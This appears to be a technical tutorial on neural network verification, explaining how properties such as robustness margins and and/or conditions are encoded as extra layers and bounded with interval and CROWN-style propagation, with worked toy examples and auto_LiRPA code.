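# Encoding verification properties as extra layers of a neural network

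## What a neural network verifier can be asked to prove

Neural network verification means proving mathematically that a trained network behaves as required on every input in some set. A proof can cover infinitely many inputs, such as all images within a small distance of a given photograph, while testing covers only the inputs somebody tried. This matters for networks that steer aircraft or screen files for malware. The field's ideas come from the verification of ordinary programs. Since 2020, research groups have run their tools on shared benchmarks in an annual contest, the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP).

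The fastest verifiers check only whether a single number computed by the network stays positive over a whole region of inputs. To prove a richer property, such as that the correct class always ranks among the top five, the user has to express it as arithmetic and attach that arithmetic to the network's output as extra layers. These are called appended layers, and the original network together with them is called the compiled network. Tools based on logic solvers accept the richer property directly as a formula, but they usually scale worse. Translating the property into layers therefore allows faster verification, though the difficulty removed from the formula can reappear as looser bounds and longer searches.

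### Properties, counterexamples and verdicts

A property consists of an input region and an output condition, and it holds if the network's outputs satisfy the condition for every input in the region. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, calls these the precondition and the postcondition. One of his examples is a collision-avoidance network for aircraft, which scores each possible manoeuvre and picks the one with the lowest score. The input region contains every situation in which the intruder is at least 55,947 feet away, the aircraft's own speed is at least 1,145 and the intruder's speed is at most 60. The output condition is that the score for doing nothing stays below 1,500. A single situation in the region where that score reaches 1,500 would be a counterexample and would refute the property.

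Researchers have studied robustness, a property of classifiers, more than any other property. A classifier outputs a raw score (also called a logit) for each class, and its answer is the class with the highest score. It is robust at an image x0 with radius ε if its answer stays the same for every image whose pixels each differ from those of x0 by at most ε. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026) writes the output condition as f(N(x)) > 0, where N is the network and f is the original class's score minus the highest other score. Robustness therefore already fits the narrow question of whether one number stays positive.

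Attacks can find counterexamples without proof machinery by following the network's gradients towards inputs that break the condition. But an attack that finds nothing does not show that the property holds, as Brix, Müller and colleagues (2023) point out in *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)*.

A verifier is sound if it never reports a proof of a false property. It is complete if, given enough time, it settles every property. An incomplete verifier computes a guaranteed lower bound on the number in question, as described in *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021). A positive bound proves the property. If the bound is negative, the true minimum may lie on either side of zero, so the verifier has to return "unknown". Katz and colleagues showed in 2017 that the exact problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case in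 polynomial time. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) gives this as the reason verifiers for large networks are usually sound but not complete.

LeCates and Wu (2026) note in *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* that their tool, like other leading ones, uses floating-point arithmetic, so its guarantees are sound only up to rounding error.

### Two ways to pose the question

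A logical front end takes the property as a formula, which the user builds by joining arithmetic constraints such as y1 − 2·y2 < 3 with and, or and not, nested to any depth. Solvers for satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) search for values of the variables that make such a formula true, or prove that none exist. Albarghouthi shows how to write the network as a formula too. For example, a ReLU, the most common activation function, with input z and output h becomes "if z > 0 then h = z, and if z ≤ 0 then h = 0". This encoding is exact, and its length grows linearly with the size of the network. The user adds the input region and the negation of the output condition, and if the solver finds the whole formula unsatisfiable, the property holds. However, solvers cannot decide every formula a user can write. The problem is NP-complete with linear constraints. With polynomial ones, the best algorithms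 that Albarghouthi cites take doubly exponential time in the worst case, and functions such as cosine make the problem undecidable.

The core of alpha-beta-CROWN accepts much less. This verifier placed first of the thirteen tools that Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, rank. In a tutorial on the tool, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, state its task in one line: verify that

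F(x) > 0 for all x in B.

B is a box, meaning each input coordinate has its own lower and upper limit, and F returns a single real number. There are no connectives, and the only variables are the inputs.

F can be any computation graph, not only a bare network, as long as the graph is a loop-free sequence of elementary operations for which the tool has bounding rules. The tutorial lists addition, multiplication, exponentials, logarithms, sines, maximum and softmax among these operations. In control engineering, Li and colleagues prove that a neural controller stabilises a machine by letting F be the amount by which an energy-like function V drops in one time step. F then contains the controller, a model of the machine and two copies of V. The tool also accepts several conditions joined with "and" or "or", but it reduces them to the same kind of bound. Any condition more complex than the sign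 of a number has to be built into F. Wang and colleagues took the same approach in 2021, remarking that a specification is in effect one more output layer, but they did not discuss it further.

### A network small enough to check by hand

The following network has one input x, which ranges over [−1, 1], two hidden neurons and three scores:

- h1 = ReLU(x) and h2 = ReLU(−x)
- y1 = h1 + h2 + 0.5, y2 = h1 and y3 = h2

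For positive x only h1 is above zero, and for negative x only h2 is. Their sum is therefore the absolute value of x, and class 1 always scores at least 0.5 higher than any other class.

Suppose a user wants to prove that y1 stays below 2. For alpha-beta-CROWN, this is written as F(x) = 2 − y1, which must be positive for every allowed x. An appended layer with a single neuron does the subtraction. Since the maximum of y1 is 1.5, the true minimum of F is 0.5 and the property holds. The remaining question is whether a verifier can prove this without trying every x.

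### Interval bounds

Bound propagation computes guaranteed bounds on a network's outputs by passing ranges, or linear bounds, through its layers. The simplest form passes intervals forward. It computes the lower end of a weighted sum from the lower end of each input with a positive weight and the upper end of each input with a negative weight, and does the reverse for the upper end. It applies a ReLU to both ends of an interval, which is safe because a ReLU never decreases as its input grows.

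In the example, x and −x both range over [−1, 1], and the rest follows:

| Quantity | Exact formula | Interval bounds | True range |
|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | max(x, 0) | [0, 1] | [0, 1] |
| h2 | max(−x, 0) | [0, 1] | [0, 1] |
| y1 | abs(x) + 0.5 | [0.5, 2.5] | [0.5, 1.5] |
| y2 | max(x, 0) | [0, 1] | [0, 1] |
| y3 | max(−x, 0) | [0, 1] | [0, 1] |

Only the interval for y1 is too wide. Its upper end of 2.5 comes from setting both h1 and h2 to 1, which no single x can do. Once h1 and h2 have separate intervals, the calculation no longer tracks that both depend on the same input. The lower bound for F = 2 − y1 is therefore −0.5, and the verdict is "unknown" although the property is true. The relaxation loss is the gap between the true minimum of 0.5 and the computed bound of −0.5, which is 1.0.

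Intervals are cheap, and verifiers use them as a first pass even when they go on to something better.

### Two lines around a ReLU

The better method keeps track of the dependence on x by bounding each nonlinear operation below and above, over a known range, with linear functions instead of constants. This pair of linear functions is called a linear relaxation.

For a ReLU the range of its input z decides what the pair looks like. If z cannot be negative, the ReLU returns z unchanged, and if z cannot be positive, it returns 0. In both cases the neuron is stable and the relaxation loses nothing. An unstable neuron has a range [l, u] with l below zero and u above it. Its upper line is the chord that joins the two ends of the graph:

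h ≤ u·(z − l)/(u − l).

Its lower line passes through the origin:

h ≥ α·z, for any slope α between 0 and 1.

Any such slope is valid because α·z is at most z when z is positive and at most 0 when z is negative. Both neurons in the example have l = −1 and u = 1, so the upper line is (z + 1)/2.

CROWN, which LeCates and Wu treat as equivalent to another method called DeepPoly, combines these lines in a backward pass from F to the input. At every stage, it holds a linear expression that is a guaranteed lower bound on F. At an affine layer (weights and biases only), it substitutes the layer's own formula, which doesn't loosen the bound. At a ReLU layer, it replaces each h with its lower line if h has a positive coefficient and with its upper line if the coefficient is negative. When the pass reaches the input, the bound has the form F(x) ≥ a·x + b. The minimum of a·x + b over a box is easy to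 find by setting each coordinate to its lower limit if its coefficient is positive and to its upper limit if it is negative.

For F = 2 − y1 the pass is short:

1. Substituting the formula for y1 gives F = 1.5 − h1 − h2, which is exact.
2. Both coefficients are −1, so both neurons take their upper lines, (x + 1)/2 for h1 and (−x + 1)/2 for h2.
3. This gives F ≥ 1.5 − (x + 1)/2 − (−x + 1)/2. The terms in x cancel, and F ≥ 0.5 for every x in the box.

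The bound equals the true minimum, and it proves the property that we could not prove with intervals. The cancellation in the last step made this possible, and it required both lines to still be functions of x.

The slope α did not affect the bound there, since neither neuron used its lower line. It does matter for proving that y1 stays positive, because both coefficients are then +1 and both neurons use their lower lines. With slopes α1 and α2, the pass gives y1 ≥ (α1 − α2)·x + 0.5, whose minimum over the box is 0.5 − |α1 − α2|. Equal slopes give 0.5, which is exact. With α1 = 1 and α2 = 0 the bound falls to −0.5, worse than the interval bound of 0.5 in the table. Standard CROWN picks the slopes by a fixed rule, while the alpha-CROWN variant adjusts them by gradient ascent to raise the bound. Since every slope between 0 and 1 gives a sound bound, the verifier can stop the optimisation at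 any point and keep the best bound found.

Deeper networks take more steps because a verifier needs a range for each ReLU's input before it can draw the lines for that ReLU. Luna, the tool by LeCates and Wu, first runs intervals through the whole network to find the unstable neurons. It then starts a separate backward pass at each hidden layer whose ranges need tightening. Finally, it runs a backward pass from the output. The starting coefficients for this last pass may come from a specification matrix, whose rows are the linear combinations of outputs to bound. A variant that needs less computation skips the passes from the hidden layers but gives looser bounds.

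Li and colleagues compare the running time of one backward pass to that of an ordinary gradient computation. In alpha-beta-CROWN, the bounds are computed by a library called auto_LiRPA. Users write the forward computation in PyTorch, a standard deep-learning framework, and the library traverses the resulting graph, so they do not derive any bounds themselves. To append a layer, they add a few lines to that code.

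### Branch and bound

If the lower bound on F is negative and no attack has found a counterexample, the verifier can use branch and bound, which splits the problem into smaller cases and computes a bound for each. The property holds if every case has a positive lower bound.

In the running example, splitting helps even a crude method. We cut the box at zero and apply plain intervals to each half. On [0, 1] the second neuron is stable at 0, so y1 lies in [0.5, 1.5] and F is at least 0.5. On [−1, 0] the first neuron is stable at 0 instead and the bound on F is the same, so this one split removes the whole relaxation loss of 1.0.

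Li and colleagues describe splitting the input box into smaller boxes. The simplest rule cuts the box's longest side in half. They often prefer a rule that uses the linear bound from the last backward pass to cut the coordinate whose coefficient times width is largest in absolute value, since that coordinate contributes most to the spread of the bound. A graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of sub-boxes at once, but the number of cuts can still grow very fast with the number of inputs. The approach therefore suits controllers with a handful of inputs and works poorly for images with thousands of pixels.

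For large inputs, the verifier can split on neurons. Wang and colleagues split an unstable ReLU into two cases, one where its input is at least zero and one where it is negative, so that the ReLU is linear in each. A network with k unstable neurons has at most 2^k such cases, and once every unstable neuron is split, no ReLU needs a relaxation. This makes the method complete, provided the bounds account for the conditions that define each case.

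Ordinary CROWN ignores the conditions that define a case. In the example, when the first neuron is active and the second is not, x ≥ 0 and y1 = x + 0.5. A backward pass that minimises y1 over the original box returns −0.5, at x = −1, which is outside the case. Beta-CROWN, developed by Wang and colleagues, subtracts a term β·x with β ≥ 0. Because x is never negative inside the case, the subtraction cannot raise the expression, so the bound stays valid. With β = 1 the terms in x cancel and the bound is 0.5, the true minimum. In larger networks, gradient ascent sets the β values together with the slopes α, which give the α,β-CROWN verifier its name. Wang and colleagues report that their method is up to three orders of magnitude faster than branch and bound with linear-programming solvers, the earlier way of enforcing these conditions.

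Li and colleagues recommend running an attack first, then one round of bound propagation without splits, and branch and bound only if neither settles the property. The run ends with a proof, a counterexample or, if the time limit expires, "unknown". The user cannot tell from "unknown" alone whether the property is false or merely hard to bound.

### VNN-LIB 1.0 and the common ground among tools

Users need a file format to give a property to a verifier. *DNNV* (2021), a framework that translated properties for several verifiers, was developed because there was no common format. VNN-LIB has since become that format. Demarchi, Guidotti and colleagues explain in *Supporting Standardization of Neural Networks Verification with VNN-LIB and CoCoNet* (2023) that it combines two existing formats, storing the network in ONNX, an exchange format for trained models, and the property in a text file written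 in the language of SMT solvers. In version 1.0, the variables X_0, X_1 and so on stand for the network's inputs, and Y_0, Y_1 and so on stand for its outputs.

The property that y1 stays below 2 looks like this, with Y_0 for y1 because the numbering starts at zero:

```
(declare-const X_0 Real)
(declare-const Y_0 Real)
(declare-const Y_1 Real)
(declare-const Y_2 Real)

(assert (>= X_0 -1.0))
(assert (<= X_0 1.0))
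(assert (>= Y_0 2.0))
```

The last line is the negation of the property the user wants to prove. In VNN-COMP, each file describes a counterexample, so the verdict "unsatisfiable" means that the property holds and "satisfiable" means that it fails. The user has to negate the property by hand, and this changes its logical form. Demarchi and colleagues give the example of a cruise-control network whose suggested acceleration must lie between −3 and 1. This property is an "and" of two inequalities, while its negation is an "or", satisfied when the acceleration is below −3 or above 1.

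VNN-LIB 1.0 borrowed its notation from a logical front end but is less general. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) lists what the format cannot express without special tooling, including properties of more than one network and properties of hidden neurons. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, the paper on its 2026 successor, add that 1.0 never had a formal syntax, so developers implemented incompatible variants. What a file may contain therefore depends on the tool that reads it, which probably explains why accounts of 1.0's arithmetic differ. Roy and colleagues write that 2.0 keeps the arithmetic operations of 1.0, while Ladner and colleagues count linear arithmetic constraints among the things that 1.0 could not specify.

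Most tools should handle a property that uses only boxes and linear inequalities, with a modest number of cases. The 2026 competition used specifications written as an "or" of "and" clauses on both inputs and outputs, and all 24 benchmarks in its regular track still came in a 1.0 version. Luna reads a file into a computation graph, a box of inputs and a set of linear inequalities on the outputs. A softmax probability or a product of two outputs doesn't fit this form, but it can be computed by extra layers in the ONNX file. The property file can then refer to the result, because it only names the network's outputs and the ONNX file determines what those outputs are.

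## Margins and other linear conditions: the specification matrix

To prove that one class outscores all the others, a user needs only linear arithmetic on the outputs. In the running example, class 1 wins at a given x if two margins are positive there. A margin is the score of one class minus the score of another:

- y1 − y2 > 0
- y1 − y3 > 0

Each margin is a weighted sum of the three scores. The weights are 1, −1 and 0 for the first margin and 1, 0 and −1 for the second. With one row per margin and one column per score, they form the specification matrix:

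```
C = [ 1  -1   0 ]
    [ 1   0  -1 ]
```

Multiplying C by the column of scores y gives both margins. *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2019) defines the matrix for any number of classes. Row i has 1 in the column of the correct class, −1 in column i and 0 everywhere else. The classifier is robust at an image if every margin has a positive lower bound. The paper's matrix also keeps a row that compares the correct class with itself. This row is all zeros, so its margin is always 0, and a user who tests for strictly positive bounds has to drop it.

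With an offset d for each row, the same form covers every linear inequality on the outputs. The condition is then Cy + d > 0, where every entry has to be positive:

| Condition | Rows of C | Offsets d |
|---|---|---|
| y1 stays below 2 | (−1, 0, 0) | 2 |
| y1 − 2·y2 stays below 3 | (−1, 2, 0) | 3 |
| y2 and y3 differ by less than 1.5 | (0, 1, −1) and (0, −1, 1) | 1.5 and 1.5 |
| Class 1 has the lowest score | (−1, 1, 0) and (−1, 0, 1) | 0 and 0 |

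The condition on the difference takes two rows because either score may be larger. The last condition matters for networks such as the collision-avoidance example, which picks the manoeuvre with the lowest score, because the usual classifier matrix has every sign wrong for them.

### Merging the matrix into the last layer

Most classifiers compute their scores with a linear layer, y = Wh + b, where h holds the values of the last hidden layer. Applying C to that formula gives

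C(Wh + b) + d = (CW)h + (Cb + d).

The right-hand side is a linear layer with weights CW and biases Cb + d, so the appended layer merges into the last layer of the original network. The compiled network has the same depth and the same nonlinear neurons as the original, but it outputs the conditions instead of the scores.

For the running example the multiplication is short:

```
W = [ 1  1 ]    b = [ 0.5 ]    CW = [ 0  1 ]    Cb = [ 0.5 ]
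    [ 1  0 ]        [ 0   ]         [ 1  0 ]         [ 0.5 ]
    [ 0  1 ]        [ 0   ]
```

The two margins are y1 − y2 = h2 + 0.5 and y1 − y3 = h1 + 0.5. A ReLU never returns a negative number, so both margins are at least 0.5 and the network always predicts class 1.

A backward pass performs this merge without changing the network. To bound individual scores, the pass starts from the identity matrix, in which each row selects one score. To bound the margins, it starts from C, and its first step through the last layer multiplies C by W. *Supplementary Materials for Towards Evaluating and Training Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* writes this step out in full, computing the merged weights before choosing a line for each ReLU according to the sign of its merged weight. The order matters because a neuron whose weights cancel in the merge needs no line.

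Luna, a tool by LeCates and Wu, appends the specification matrix C as an extra affine layer. For the constraint y1 ≤ y2, it bounds an auxiliary variable a = y1 − y2. The passes that tighten hidden layers still start from the identity matrix because they bound individual neurons. If the property file contains no output condition, Luna also uses the identity for the final pass and returns a range for each score.

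### Why separate bounds on the scores fail

Without the matrix, a user could bound each score separately and subtract the upper bound of y1's competitor, y2, from the lower bound of y1. This gives a sound lower bound on the margin y1 − y2, but it proves nothing in the example.

We use slope 0 for the lower line of each ReLU, so h1 ≥ 0 and h2 ≥ 0. Standard CROWN would also pick this slope. In the rule that Zhang and colleagues describe, the slope is 1 if the upper end of the neuron's input range is larger in absolute value than the lower end, and 0 otherwise. Here both ends have absolute value 1, so the slope is 0.

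1. For y1 = h1 + h2 + 0.5, both lower lines are 0, so y1 ≥ 0.5.
2. For y2 = h1, the upper line is (x + 1)/2, which reaches 1 at x = 1, so y2 ≤ 1.
3. Subtracting gives y1 − y2 ≥ 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, and the verdict is "unknown".

The merged row is h2 + 0.5. Its only ReLU has a positive weight, so the pass uses the lower line h2 ≥ 0 and gives a bound of 0.5, which is the true minimum.

The difference comes from h1, which adds the same amount to y1 and to y2. When we bound the scores separately, h1 is 0 in the first calculation and 1 in the second, although it has a single value for any given x. In the merged row, its weight is 1 − 1 = 0.

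Tighter bounds on the individual scores would not help. The exact ranges are [0.5, 1.5] for y1 and [0, 1] for y2, and the lower bound on the margin computed from them is still 0.5 − 1 = −0.5. This bound is too low because it combines the lowest y1, which occurs at x = 0, with the highest y2, which occurs at x = 1.

| Method for y1 − y2 | Lower bound |
|---|---|
| Intervals on each score, then subtraction | −0.5 |
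| Exact range of each score, then subtraction | −0.5 |
| Intervals on the merged row | 0.5 |
| Backward pass from C, slope 0 | 0.5 |
| Backward pass from C, slope 1 | −0.5 |

The last row of the table shows that merging does not make up for a badly chosen slope. With slope 1, the lower line of the second neuron is h2 ≥ −x, and the bound 0.5 − x falls to −0.5 at x = 1. Alpha-CROWN can avoid this by adjusting the slope to raise the bound on the margin itself.

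### From interval training to the CROWN family

Merging matters most for plain intervals, because they lose the connection between scores at once. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, used it to train classifiers for which intervals alone could prove robustness. They write a linear specification as c·y + d ≤ 0, the opposite sign convention, and look for an upper bound. Instead of computing intervals for the scores, they stop at the last hidden layer and replace the specification's weights and offset by

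c′ = Wᵀc and d′ = c·b + d.

They call this eliding the last layer and show that the resulting bound is never looser than the one from separate score intervals. The box of score intervals contains every score vector that the box of hidden values can produce, plus others that it cannot, so the maximum over the box of score intervals is at least as high.

Gowal and colleagues combined the merge with other changes, including a new loss function and a schedule that gradually enlarged the input region during training. Together, these changes lowered the verified error on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, from 78.22% to 67.96% at a radius of 8/255. Verified error is the share of test images for which the verifier cannot prove the correct answer.

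A year later, Zhang and colleagues introduced CROWN-IBP, which combines interval bounds for the hidden layers with a single backward pass from the output. They too assume that C is already part of the last weight matrix. Since the pass begins with one row per class instead of one row per hidden neuron, the matrices it carries back stay small. Xu, Shi and colleagues then extended the backward pass to general computation graphs in *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (2020) and released it as auto_LiRPA.

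### Passing C to auto_LiRPA

In auto_LiRPA, the user passes the matrix as the argument C of the function compute_bounds. The library's documentation, auto_LiRPA's *API Usage*, describes it as an additional linear layer, usually one that turns scores into margins. The running example looks like this:

```python
import torch
import torch.nn as nn
from auto_LiRPA import BoundedModule, BoundedTensor, PerturbationLpNorm

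net = nn.Sequential(nn.Linear(1, 2), nn.ReLU(), nn.Linear(2, 3))
with torch.no_grad():
    net[0].weight.copy_(torch.tensor([[1.], [-1.]]))
    net[0].bias.zero_()
    net[2].weight.copy_(torch.tensor([[1., 1.], [1., 0.], [0., 1.]]))
    net[2].bias.copy_(torch.tensor([0.5, 0., 0.]))

x0 = torch.zeros(1, 1)                       # centre of the box
model = BoundedModule(net, x0)
box = PerturbationLpNorm(norm=float("inf"), eps=1.0)
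x = BoundedTensor(x0, box)                   # x in [-1, 1]

C = torch.tensor([[[1., -1.,  0.],           # y1 - y2
                   [1.,  0., -1.]]])         # y1 - y3
lb, _ = model.compute_bounds(x=(x,), C=C, method="CROWN",
                             bound_upper=False)
```

With slope 0, both entries of lb are 0.5. The matrix has three dimensions because the library handles a batch of inputs at once, and each input can have its own C. Setting bound_upper to False skips the upper bounds, which the proof does not need. There is no argument for the offset d, but d is a constant, so the user can add it to lb afterwards.

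The example in auto_LiRPA's *Quick Start* calls the same function without C and gets a range for each output. A user who follows it and subtracts one range from another gets the −0.5 calculated above.

For ten classes, C has nine rows and ten columns per image. The following lines build it for one image with a given label:

```python
I = torch.eye(10)
C = I[label] - I                        # row i: correct class minus class i
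C = C[torch.arange(10) != label]        # drop the all-zero row, leaving 9 x 10
C = C.unsqueeze(0)                      # add the batch dimension
```

If the label is 3, the first row has −1 in column 0 and 1 in column 3. *eval_models.py*, a script that measures verified error with several bounds of the CROWN family, builds these matrices for a whole batch. For each example, it takes the smallest of the nine lower bounds and counts an error if it is below zero. A bound of exactly zero passes even though it allows a tie, so ruling out ties requires a positive bound. The script can also use the identity matrix in place of C, which bounds each class's score separately. It then compares the correct class's lower bound with the highest upper bound among the other classes.

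CTRAIN, a library for training verifiable networks, makes the same call in its *crown* module. The module builds C from the labels, passes it to compute_bounds and computes only lower bounds by default.

### What each row costs

A backward pass carries one set of coefficients per row of C, so its time and memory grow with the number of rows. How much this matters depends on how the verifier bounds the hidden layers. For a network with L layers of n neurons each and K outputs, Zhang and colleagues put the cost of ordinary CROWN in proportion to

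L·n²·(L·n + K).

The term L·n comes from the separate backward passes for the hidden layers, and K comes from the final pass. With five layers of 1,000 neurons and ten outputs, L·n is 5,000 and K is 10, so by this rough count the rows add about 0.2% to the work. CROWN-IBP replaces the hidden-layer passes with interval bounds, which take little computation. Its backward pass then takes work proportional to L·n²·K, about K times that of running the network once, and the number of rows becomes the main factor in the total.

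Xu and colleagues measured this overhead in training, where the bounds are recomputed at every step. On CIFAR-10, one epoch of ordinary training for a ResNeXt network took 14.78 seconds. Training with intervals took 2.2 times as long, and training with a backward pass for all ten classes took about 9 times as much time and memory. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, training with the backward pass ran out of memory for every network they tried at their chosen batch size. To avoid this, they fused the training loss into the graph, which leaves a single output to bound.

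Someone who only wants to verify a finished network can save memory more simply by passing C a few rows at a time, since each row is a separate calculation. In standard CROWN, the bounds on the hidden layers do not depend on C, so the user can reuse them from an earlier call by passing them to compute_bounds through the interm_bounds argument. Splitting C this way takes longer but does not change the bounds.

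### Why "and" needs no extra layer

The condition that class 1 wins joins two inequalities with "and". C doesn't compute the "and" and doesn't need to, because the property must hold for every input in the region. "For every x, both margins are positive" means the same as "the first margin is positive for every x, and the second margin is positive for every x", so the verifier can prove the rows one by one. In a VNN-LIB file, where the user writes the negation, the same property appears as "y1 ≤ y2 or y1 ≤ y3", and each branch of the "or" supplies one row.

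The alternative to separate rows is to compute the smallest margin inside the network and bound that single number, as in the definition of robustness that uses the highest other score. In the example, this number is min(h1, h2) + 0.5. The minimum is nonlinear, so a linear verifier would have to relax it and could lose precision, whereas separate rows don't require computing a minimum.

The verifier can also spend its time on the rows that need it. As Li and colleagues describe it, alpha-beta-CROWN puts every inequality of an "and" on the list of open cases for branch and bound, and removes each one once it is certified. If the first backward pass proves a row, that row needs no splitting. If the verifier proves eight of nine rows, the user also learns which rival class it has not ruled out.

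### What the matrix loses and what it cannot express

In exact arithmetic, the matrix introduces no encoding error (a difference in meaning between the original condition and the compiled one), because Cy + d > 0 only rewrites the original condition. It also adds no relaxation loss, because a backward pass handles affine layers exactly. Any gap between the computed margin and the true minimum comes from relaxing the original network's nonlinear neurons, as with the slope of 1 above. In floating-point arithmetic, computing CW can introduce small rounding errors.

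An appended layer loses precision if it stays separate from the last layer and the verifier passes only intervals forward. Storing the merged weights CW in the network file avoids this loss. If the file ends in a softmax, which turns scores into probabilities, C has no linear layer to merge with, and the verifier has to relax the softmax first. For a comparison between classes, the user can delete the softmax because it doesn't change their order.

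Each row of C allows the outputs on one side of a flat boundary, and several rows together allow the region where all those sides overlap. Every point on the line segment between two allowed outputs is therefore allowed too, and C cannot express a condition that lacks this property. For example, if y2 and y3 must differ by at least 1, the pairs (1, 0) and (0, 1) satisfy the condition but their midpoint (0.5, 0.5) does not, so no matrix can express it. The condition is an "or", since either y2 must exceed y3 by at least 1 or y3 must exceed y2 by at least 1.

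Unlike a logical front end, the matrix form does not accept the negation of every formula. Negating one row gives another row, but negating two rows joined by "and" gives an "or". Conditions that involve products of outputs, or thresholds on softmax probabilities, generally have curved boundaries, which no finite set of rows can reproduce exactly. C has a column for each output but none for the inputs, so a condition such as y1 > x requires the network to pass the input through to the output first.

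## And, or and top-k conditions

A verifier can prove an "and" one row at a time, but this does not work for an "or". Suppose the condition in the running example is that y2 or y3 stays below 0.6. It holds for every x in [−1, 1], because y3 is zero when x is positive and y2 is zero when x is negative. But neither half holds for every x, since y2 reaches 1 at x = 1 and y3 reaches 1 at x = −1. The half that holds depends on the input, so the compiled network has to compute the "or" itself.

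### From a formula to one number

Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, gave an exact way to do this. They turn each linear inequality into a number that is at least zero exactly when the inequality holds, and then combine the numbers:

| Formula | Number |
|---|---|
| c·y + d ≥ 0 | c·y + d |
| A or B | max(a, b) |
| A and B | min(a, b) |
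| not A | −a |

Here a and b are the numbers for A and B. The largest of several numbers is at least zero if any of them is, and the smallest is at least zero only if all of them are. The row for "not" is a small addition to their scheme, and it works because changing the sign turns a maximum into a minimum, just as negation turns an "or" into an "and".

Applying these rules from the inside of a formula outwards gives a single number F, however deeply the formula is nested. The condition holds at an input if F is positive there and fails if F is negative. When F is exactly zero, a formula that mixes "at least" and "more than" may be true or false, and such mixtures arise because "not" turns one into the other. Proving F > 0 over the whole region is always enough to show that the condition holds throughout it.

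The previous section's example of a condition that no matrix can express, that y2 and y3 differ by at least 1, becomes

F = max(y2 − y3 − 1, y3 − y2 − 1).

In the running example, y2 − y3 equals x, so F is |x| − 1. At x = 0, F is −1, and x = 0 is a counterexample.

Earlier work split properties with several "or"s into separate queries, but this encoding lets one procedure handle them all. Bunel and colleagues point out that the conversion does not make the problem easier to solve.

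### Max and min as ReLUs

A verifier that has no bounding rule for max can still handle it, because one ReLU is enough:

max(a, b) = b + ReLU(a − b).

If a is larger, the ReLU adds the difference and the result is a. Otherwise it adds nothing and the result is b. The minimum uses the same ReLU, since min(a, b) = a − ReLU(a − b).

For the condition that y2 or y3 stays below 0.6, the two numbers are 0.6 − y2 and 0.6 − y3, and the formula gives

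F = 0.6 − y3 + ReLU(y3 − y2).

At x = 1 this is 0.6 − 0 + 0, and at x = −1 it is 0.6 − 1 + 1. F is in fact 0.6 for every x in the box, so the property holds with room to spare. In PyTorch the appended layer takes three lines:

```python
class Compiled(nn.Module):
    def __init__(self, net):
        super().__init__()
        self.net = net

    def forward(self, x):
        y = self.net(x)
        a = 0.6 - y[:, 1:2]              # y2 below 0.6
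        b = 0.6 - y[:, 2:3]              # y3 below 0.6
        return b + torch.relu(a - b)     # a or b
```

Computing the maximum of k numbers takes k − 1 such steps, which need about log2(k) layers if arranged as a knockout tournament. A formula with n inequalities therefore needs n − 1 ReLUs, whatever its mix of "and" and "or".

In the code, b bypasses the ReLU and is added afterwards. Some tools accept only plain stacks in which every value passes through every ReLU layer. For those, Bunel and colleagues use

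max(a, b) = ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − l) + l,

where l is a lower bound on b computed in advance, for instance with intervals. As b − l is never negative, the second ReLU is stable. The first ReLU is usually unstable, and how tightly a verifier can bound it is a separate matter from whether the encoding is exact.

### One network per way of failing: DNNV and DNNF

*DNNV* gets from a formula to the narrow question by a different route. It produces several compiled networks, each with a very simple appended part:

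1. Negate the property and multiply it out into an "or" of "and"s, which logicians call disjunctive normal form. Each "and" describes one way for the network to fail.
2. Write every inequality in an "and" as g ≤ 0, where g is a linear expression in the scores.
3. Append one ReLU neuron per inequality and a neuron for their sum, s = ReLU(g1) + … + ReLU(gn).
4. Ask the verifier to prove that s is positive over the whole region.

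ReLU(g) is zero if g ≤ 0 and positive otherwise. The sum is therefore zero exactly when every inequality in the "and" holds, which makes the input a counterexample. DNNV also appends a second output that is always zero, so the compiled network looks like a classifier with two classes. Any robustness verifier can then check whether class 0 always has the higher score. The original property is true if the verifier succeeds for every "and" on the list.

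In one of the paper's examples, a network sorts pictures of clothing into ten classes. If it classifies a picture as a coat, the score for "pullover" must not be lower than the score for "sneaker". The network fails if "coat" scores higher than each of the other nine classes and "pullover" scores lower than "sneaker". These ten inequalities are all joined by "and", so a single compiled network with ten extra ReLUs is enough.

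The tool's documentation, DNNV's *Property Reduction*, works through a case that needs two. DroNet is a network that steers a small drone and predicts from each camera image a steering angle and a probability of collision. If the probability is at most 0.1, the angle must stay within 5 degrees either way. The drone can break this rule by steering too far left or too far right:

- probability ≤ 0.1 and angle < −5
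- probability ≤ 0.1 and angle > 5

Each line gets its own copy of DroNet with two ReLUs and a sum appended.

Unlike a maximum over the same inequalities, the sum needs only one layer of ReLUs, however many there are. But multiplying out the negated property can produce many networks to verify. Ten two-way "or"s joined by "and" become 2^10 = 1,024 "and"s, and the verifier has to run on 1,024 networks without reusing results from one on the next.

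Strict inequalities need a workaround because the construction handles only constraints of the form g ≤ 0. DNNV replaces "angle < −5" with "angle ≤ the largest representable number below −5". The proof that the reduction is exact assumes such a number exists, which is true for floating-point numbers but not for real numbers. A verifier that works with real numbers could therefore miss a violation between that number and −5. In practice, the verifier's rounding errors are likely to be at least as large as this gap.

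The same group used this reduction in DNNF, which Shriver, Elbaum and Dwyer describe in *Reducing DNN Properties to Enable Falsification with Adversarial Attacks*. Most attacks on neural networks look for inputs that change a classifier's answer. After the reduction, they can look for violations of any and/or formula over linear inequalities. DNNF also adds a layer in front of the network that scales inputs from the range 0 to 1 to the actual input box, so that every problem has the same input region. It copies the inputs to the end of the network too, where the appended layers can compare them with the outputs. *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)* (2021) lists DNNF as a tool that searches for counterexamples but cannot prove properties. This limit comes from the attacks, since the reduction also works for proofs.

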